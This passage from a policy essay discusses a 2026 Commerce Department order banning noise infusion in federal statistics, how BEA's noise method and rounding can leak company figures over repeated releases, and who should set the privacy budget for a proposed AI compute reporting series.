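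The ban might not apply if BIS paid the Census Bureau to produce the series. The order exempts work that another agency pays for, as long as the work uses no data protected by the confidentiality laws for the Census Bureau's and BEA's own collections. A table based only on BIS filings would probably be exempt. If the Census Bureau combined those filings with its own business surveys, the ban would apply.

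*Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026), a critical briefing from the Association of Public Data Users (APDU), points out that the Census Bureau runs surveys for other agencies and that there is no public list of the affected ones. APDU also worries about agencies outside the order's scope, because they have often adopted privacy methods the Census Bureau developed first.

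### Delays, lawsuits and Congress

The ban soon disrupted the American Community Survey, which provides detailed population figures between censuses. On August 4, the Census Bureau (2026) said it had not yet set a release date for the 2025 one-year estimates, because it was assessing the order and looking for methods that complied with it. In a letter to the Secretary a month later, The Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organizations, called the delay a direct result of the order. On December 4, the Census Bureau (2026) said it was working toward releasing the survey's five-year estimates in January 2027. It expects to finish changing the survey's methods by 2029 and plans to publish demonstration data for the 2030 census in mid-2027.

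No lawsuit against the order is known as of early December 2026. In 2025, America First Legal, a group that White House official Stephen Miller co-founded, challenged the use of noise, through differential privacy, in the 2020 census. According to Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*, a three-judge court ruled that the group had sued too late, and its refiled case concerns a different statistical technique.

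Congress has not overturned the order either. Talking Points Memo's *How a Democratic Congress Could Stop the Right-Wing Census Takeover* (2026) describes two ways Congress could block Commerce Department policies on the census. It could pass a separate law, which President Trump would probably veto, or add a condition to a spending bill, which is harder to veto because he would have to reject the whole bill. Democrats won both houses in November 2026 and take control in January.

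### The case for the ban and the case against it

The department's main reasons for the ban are accuracy and public trust. Under the order, the department's primary objective is to give the public accurate and objective information. Kristen Eichamer, a department spokesperson, told NPR that "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" had undermined confidence in its products. The Census Bureau says noise had raised concerns that its statistics were less accurate and trustworthy.

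There is evidence for these concerns. The 2020 census tables include blocks that have residents but only vacant homes, and the Bureau published figures on census responses that the National Academies' panel considered unusable. Rounding is also easier to explain. If an agency rounds to the nearest five, a published 10 means the true count is between 8 and 12, whereas Gaussian noise has no such limit. The people whom noise protects may not benefit overall. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026) reports that a Bureau official said at a statistical conference in August that privacy methods had historically hurt small groups most.

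Critics reply that the public will lose more information under the ban than it did to noise. The agencies still have a legal duty of confidentiality, and Desfontaines argues in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that taking away some of their tools can only make the available compromises worse. He says the Bureau chose differential privacy for 2020 because, of the methods that stopped the attack on the 2010 tables, it kept the data most useful. John Abowd, the Bureau's former chief scientist, expects most people who draw voting districts to find coarsened data unusable. APDU notes that 33 counties in Kansas have fewer than 4,000 residents, so even county figures may be difficult to publish. At the August conference, Bureau officials conceded that they would have to stop publishing some data.

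Beth Jarosz of Georgetown University told NPR that people's information could be at risk if the agencies kept publishing the same amount of data without adding noise.

The critics also object to how the department made the decision. Georgetown CCF's *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) points out that the order took effect immediately, without public comment, and overrode the agencies' own experts. The Census Bureau says it gave technical guidance on the new policies. Senator Elizabeth Warren has asked whether enough technical evidence supported the order, according to Brookings' *What’s the noise?*, and the department has not made a strong public case for it. Eichamer did not respond when NPR asked her for examples of indiscriminate noise.

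The critics have the better argument on accuracy, because rounding and grouping also introduce errors, and a missing table gives readers no information. The department has a stronger case on trust, because implausible figures make readers doubt a whole publication, but it has offered no evidence that readers will trust rounded figures more. A compute series would lose less detail than a census because each report would have only a few figures. However, it would be more exposed to leaks over time because each report would describe the same few companies.

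### The foreign-investment statistics

BEA's statistics on foreign investment in the United States are the closest existing case to a compute series, because they come from companies and a few large transactions can dominate a table. BEA keeps even the fact that a company has filed confidential. For years it protected the companies by suppressing figures. In April 2026, *Noise Infusion at BEA* (Bockrath and Yorgason 2026) explained how the agency planned to switch to adding noise with its June 10 release.

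BEA decided which figures to suppress by checking how closely the second-largest company in a cell could estimate the largest company's figure. Suppose three companies invested $600 million, $300 million and $60 million. The second company can subtract its own $300 million from the $960 million total to get $660 million, which is only 10 percent above the largest company's true figure. If BEA's secret threshold were 15 percent, BEA would suppress the total. It would also have to hide some harmless figures so that nobody could recover the total by subtraction. In all, about 40 percent of the cells in these tables were missing.

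The new method, which three Census Bureau researchers proposed in 1996, would have let BEA publish every cell. It changes each company's figure by a random percentage before adding the figures up. If a company reported $500 million and drew −8 percent, BEA would count it as $460 million. BEA planned to exclude percentages close to zero, so that it could never publish a lone company's figure almost unchanged.

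Bockrath and Yorgason simulated the noise 500 times on the tables for 2017 to 2024. The noise usually changed the headline investment total by less than 2 percent and never by more than 4.5 percent. Investment figures that BEA would have suppressed for directly exposing a company changed by a size-weighted average of 4.7 percent. BEA's ordinary annual updates change the published figures by a median of roughly 14 percent.

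The method is not differentially private, and BEA did not claim that it was. Bockrath and Yorgason explain that differential privacy is hard to apply when a few companies are much larger than the rest, because the statistics are then accurate enough to be useful only if the privacy guarantees are relatively weak. They also note that users do not always understand the newer methods.

The Secretary signed the order six days before the planned release. BEA says it was "poised" to use noise but has used aggregation and rounding instead, which it expects to provide more data while still protecting companies.

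### How BEA's noise would have behaved over time

BEA would have used the same altered figure for a company in every table of a release, which would have made the noise harder to average out. In the simulations, figures that BEA did not revise also kept the same noise from one release to the next. Both are sensible precautions against the averaging attack described earlier.

Using noise over successive periods is more difficult. It mattered little whether BEA drew new noise factors each year for large foreign investments, because these are irregular and the same companies seldom make up the same cell two years in a row. But in BEA's other surveys, similar companies report similar activities every period, as AI developers would in a compute series.

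Suppose one company is alone in a cell, its computing capacity stays at 100 units for forty quarters, and the agency draws a new factor each quarter. In one of Bockrath and Yorgason's illustrations, the factors are spread evenly between 3 and 15 percent in either direction. A single published figure then has a root-mean-square error of nearly 10 percent, but the average of all forty is typically off by only about 1.5 percent. A rival can do better by taking the midpoint between the highest and lowest published figures. With forty reports, both are usually close to the limits of the noise, and the midpoint is typically within about 0.4 percent of the truth. The rival needs to know only that the secret limits are the same in both directions.

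The agency could keep the company's factor the same every quarter so that averaging the reports would not remove it, but this would not protect the company's growth rate. If its capacity rises from 100 to 150 and its permanent factor is +8 percent, the published figures are 108 and 162, which show the exact growth of 50 percent. And if the company ever announces its capacity for one quarter, anyone can calculate the factor and recover all the other figures. Bockrath and Yorgason recognized the problem with growth rates and suggested factors that are similar, but not identical, from one period to the next. This is a compromise between the two weaknesses, and without a formal privacy account nobody can tell how much protection is left after forty reports.

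The method would not work for a count of training runs. A company with no runs would contribute exactly zero, since any percentage of zero is zero. A company with three runs would contribute between 2.55 and 3.45, which always rounds to three. The method could suit figures such as computing capacity or spending, if it is not a secret that a company is active.

### How rounded figures leak

If the agency replaced noise with rounding, a rival could still combine rounded figures for overlapping periods, although there would be no random draws to average. Suppose companies start two large runs in each quarter of a year, and the agency rounds every published figure to the nearest five.

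| Period | True count | Published figure | Counts that would round to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the four quarters | 2 | 0 | 0, 1 or 2 |
| The whole year | 8 | 10 | 8, 9, 10, 11 or 12 |

The four quarterly figures show that no quarter had more than two runs, so the year had at most eight. The annual figure shows that the year had at least eight. Every quarter must therefore have had exactly two runs, which none of the five figures reveals on its own.

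Such a complete disclosure is unusual. At higher counts, if the last digits are evenly spread, an annual total reveals all four quarterly counts about once in 300 years. In most years it only rules out some combinations. But any other total the agency adds, by region or chip type, rules out more, and nothing tracks how close the series is to revealing a particular count.

Rounding a single figure to the nearest five gives a typical (root-mean-square) error of 1.4 runs, the same as Laplace noise at ε = 1. Many readers would prefer rounding because its error is never more than two runs. But in the worst case, rounding exposes companies more. At ε = 1, the rival in the earlier example, who knows every run but one, can never become more than 73 percent sure of that run. With rounding, the rival usually learns nothing, but becomes certain if the true count is 3, 8 or 13, because the missing run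 then changes the published figure. This happens for about one count in five.

These small chances add up over repeated reports. If the agency publishes forty rounded running totals and the last digits are evenly spread, there is about a one in 7,500 chance that none of them exposes a first-quarter run to such a rival. If a company starts one run every quarter, forty rounded quarterly counts would confirm about eight of its runs with certainty.

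Rounding errors also don't cancel out. If companies start two runs every quarter for ten years, the agency would publish 40 zeros while 80 runs took place. If it instead added noise with a standard deviation of 2 runs to each quarterly count, the 40 noisy counts would sum to about 80, with a standard deviation of 13. The agency could correct the rounded series by occasionally publishing a total, but in the example, such a total revealed the quarterly counts.

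An agency that has to use rounding can reduce the danger by publishing less. It could release one annual count in broad bands, such as 10 to 19, with no quarterly figures. Before each release, it could also list every combination of true counts that fits all the published figures, and hold back a figure if too few combinations remain. This is easy with a short series. The agency would have to set this rule in advance, because a decision to hold back a figure can reveal something about the count. The check helps but is incomplete, because the agency does not know what each rival already knows.

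### Choosing between privacy and accuracy

*An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices* (Abowd and Schmutte, 2019) treats the choice of ε as an economic problem. An agency can publish more accurate figures only by giving up some privacy, and mathematics determines how much. The best ε is where the harm to society from losing a little more privacy equals the benefit of slightly more accurate statistics. Finding it requires knowing how much people value privacy and accuracy, which Abowd and Schmutte say needs much more research.

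For a company that starts one run every quarter, cutting the noise in each count from 4 runs to 2 raises the ρ of each report from 0.03 to 0.125. Cutting it again, from 2 runs to 1, raises ρ to 0.5. The second cut adds about four times as much privacy loss as the first but removes half as much noise. Whether it is worthwhile depends on what the public would do with the better figures and how much the company would lose.

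In a census, the people who lose privacy also benefit from the statistics, for instance through better schools or fairer districts. With compute reports, a handful of companies would lose privacy while legislators, researchers and voters would get most of the benefit, so anyone who represents only one of these groups will probably make a poor choice of epsilon.

For *Differential Privacy in Practice* (2019), Cynthia Dwork, Nitin Kohli and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed people who had put differential privacy into use and found no consensus on how to choose epsilon. They proposed a public "Epsilon Registry", where organizations would record their choices so that others could compare and criticize them.

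The NIST guidelines by Near and colleagues, Special Publication 800-226, help people evaluate a privacy guarantee but don't prescribe one value of epsilon for every use. NIST is part of the Commerce Department, so the department has official guidance on a method that two of its other agencies are not allowed to use. The guidelines arrange the parts of a guarantee in a pyramid, with epsilon and the protected unit at the top. Things that can undermine the guarantee, such as faulty software, are below them, and data collection and security are at the bottom.

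The pyramid suggests that whoever chooses epsilon should also choose the protected unit. If a board set only epsilon, the agency could switch from protecting a company's whole quarter to protecting a single run, add much less noise, and still advertise the same epsilon. The board should therefore decide which totals are published exactly and when the budget renews, too.

### Five possible decision-makers

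The table compares five bodies that could make these choices. The last column matters most for a recurring series, because the first budget does little to limit privacy loss if nobody can refuse later requests for more tables.

| Decision-maker | Expertise | Conflict of interest | Accountability | Power to refuse later requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting agency | Knows the filings, may lack privacy specialists | Needs the companies' cooperation | To its department and Congress | Weak |
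| Statistical agency's committee | Strong on methods | Hears mostly from data users | Indirect | Moderate, until a superior intervenes |
| Legislature | Weak on methods | Lobbying, and its own demand for data | Direct, through elections | Strong over agencies, weak over itself |
| Independent board | Depends on its members | Low if members have no ties to the industry | Through published reasons and fixed terms | Strong if a law grants it |
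| Reporting companies | Know best what disclosure would cost them | Severe | To their owners | Strong, and likely to be overused |

**The collecting agency** would understand the data best. BIS or EIA would know what companies had filed, how often they corrected it, and whether a surprising count was a mistake. But an agency that depends on voluntary answers has a reason to offer companies more privacy than the public interest requires. It would also find it hard to refuse its own superiors. If a minister wanted a regional breakdown before a speech, the officials responsible for the privacy budget would probably be several ranks below the minister.

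**A statistical agency's committee** would be more used to defending confidentiality. The Census Bureau's committee had good technical advice, but it gave way to data users and never set an overall limit for the 2020 census. In a compute series, the companies would probably push such a committee toward stronger confidentiality instead.

The June order replaced every earlier Commerce Department policy that conflicted with it, including any that allowed the agencies to use noise. BEA had spent years studying the method and had to stop using it within a week of the first official release. A ten-year series would span several presidential terms, so its designers should expect similar interventions.

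Changing methods mid-series could be worse for companies than using either method alone. Suppose an agency published a noisy count of 6.3 for one quarter, and a new secretary later ordered it to reissue the old figures with rounding. A reissued figure of 5 would prove that the true count was between 3 and 7, which the noisy count could not do. Any new rule should therefore apply only to new filings, much as the June order left existing products unchanged.

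**A legislature** has the clearest right to decide how much privacy companies should give up for the public's benefit. It can also protect a series from later officials, because statutes override the June order. But legislators have neither the time nor the training to choose ρ, and a number in a law would be hard to correct. When a new proof halved the reported ρ of one 2020 census file, the Census Bureau could simply publish the correction. If the number had been in a law, the legislature would have had to amend it.

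Legislators are also among the people most likely to ask for more detail. A limit in law would stop an agency from giving them an extra table, but they could still pass another law to get it. They would at least have to do so in public and by majority vote, which is harder than calling the agency.

**An independent board** could include privacy specialists, statisticians, people who use the figures and someone with experience of the AI industry. Its members should have no financial ties to the reporting companies, which might be difficult because many people who understand large training runs work for one of them or own its shares. Voters could not remove the board, so it should publish the reasons for its decisions and its members should serve fixed terms. It should also be established by law, because a new departmental order could abolish a board that exists only under departmental policy.

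**The reporting companies** know things nobody else does, such as how much it would hurt them if a rival learned of a failed run. They should be able to explain this to the decision-maker in confidence. But if they controlled the budget, they could choose an ε so small that the public learned nothing from the series, and still claim to be transparent. An industry body that published its own statistics would have the same conflict of interest. Large companies might also prefer different rules from small ones, because a newcomer has more to lose from a count of active developers.

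Apple's undisclosed daily budget shows that companies can also choose too little privacy when the data belong to their users. In a compute series, companies would be protecting their own data, so they would be tempted to add too much noise. In either case, outsiders could check the choice only if the parameters were public.

### A division of responsibilities

These weaknesses are a reason to divide the decision. A legislature could decide what the series is for, whether it should protect single runs or companies, and what kinds of figures readers need. It could then give an independent board the power to set ρ and require it to publish the number and the reasons. The collecting agency would run the software and add the noise.

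The board should set a limit on privacy loss for each quarter's filings before the first company reports. Legislators, researchers and companies could propose uses for the budget left after the headline count. The board would run the privacy filter described earlier and refuse any table that would push the total over the limit, even one requested by the department that paid for the series.

The board's public register could follow the proposal by Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan. For each release, it should show the protected unit, the ρ used, the total so far, the list of exact figures and the date any budget renews. Companies could then check what they were promised, and critics could dispute a specific number. If the publisher has to use rounding, as the Census Bureau and BEA now do, the board would have no ρ to add up. It could still approve a fixed list of tables in advance and refuse all others,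 which would limit the leaks without measuring them.

The limit would have to be changeable, because nobody can foresee in 2027 what the public will need to know about AI in 2035. The legislature could let the board raise it after a public hearing, but only for future filings, so that earlier promises still hold.
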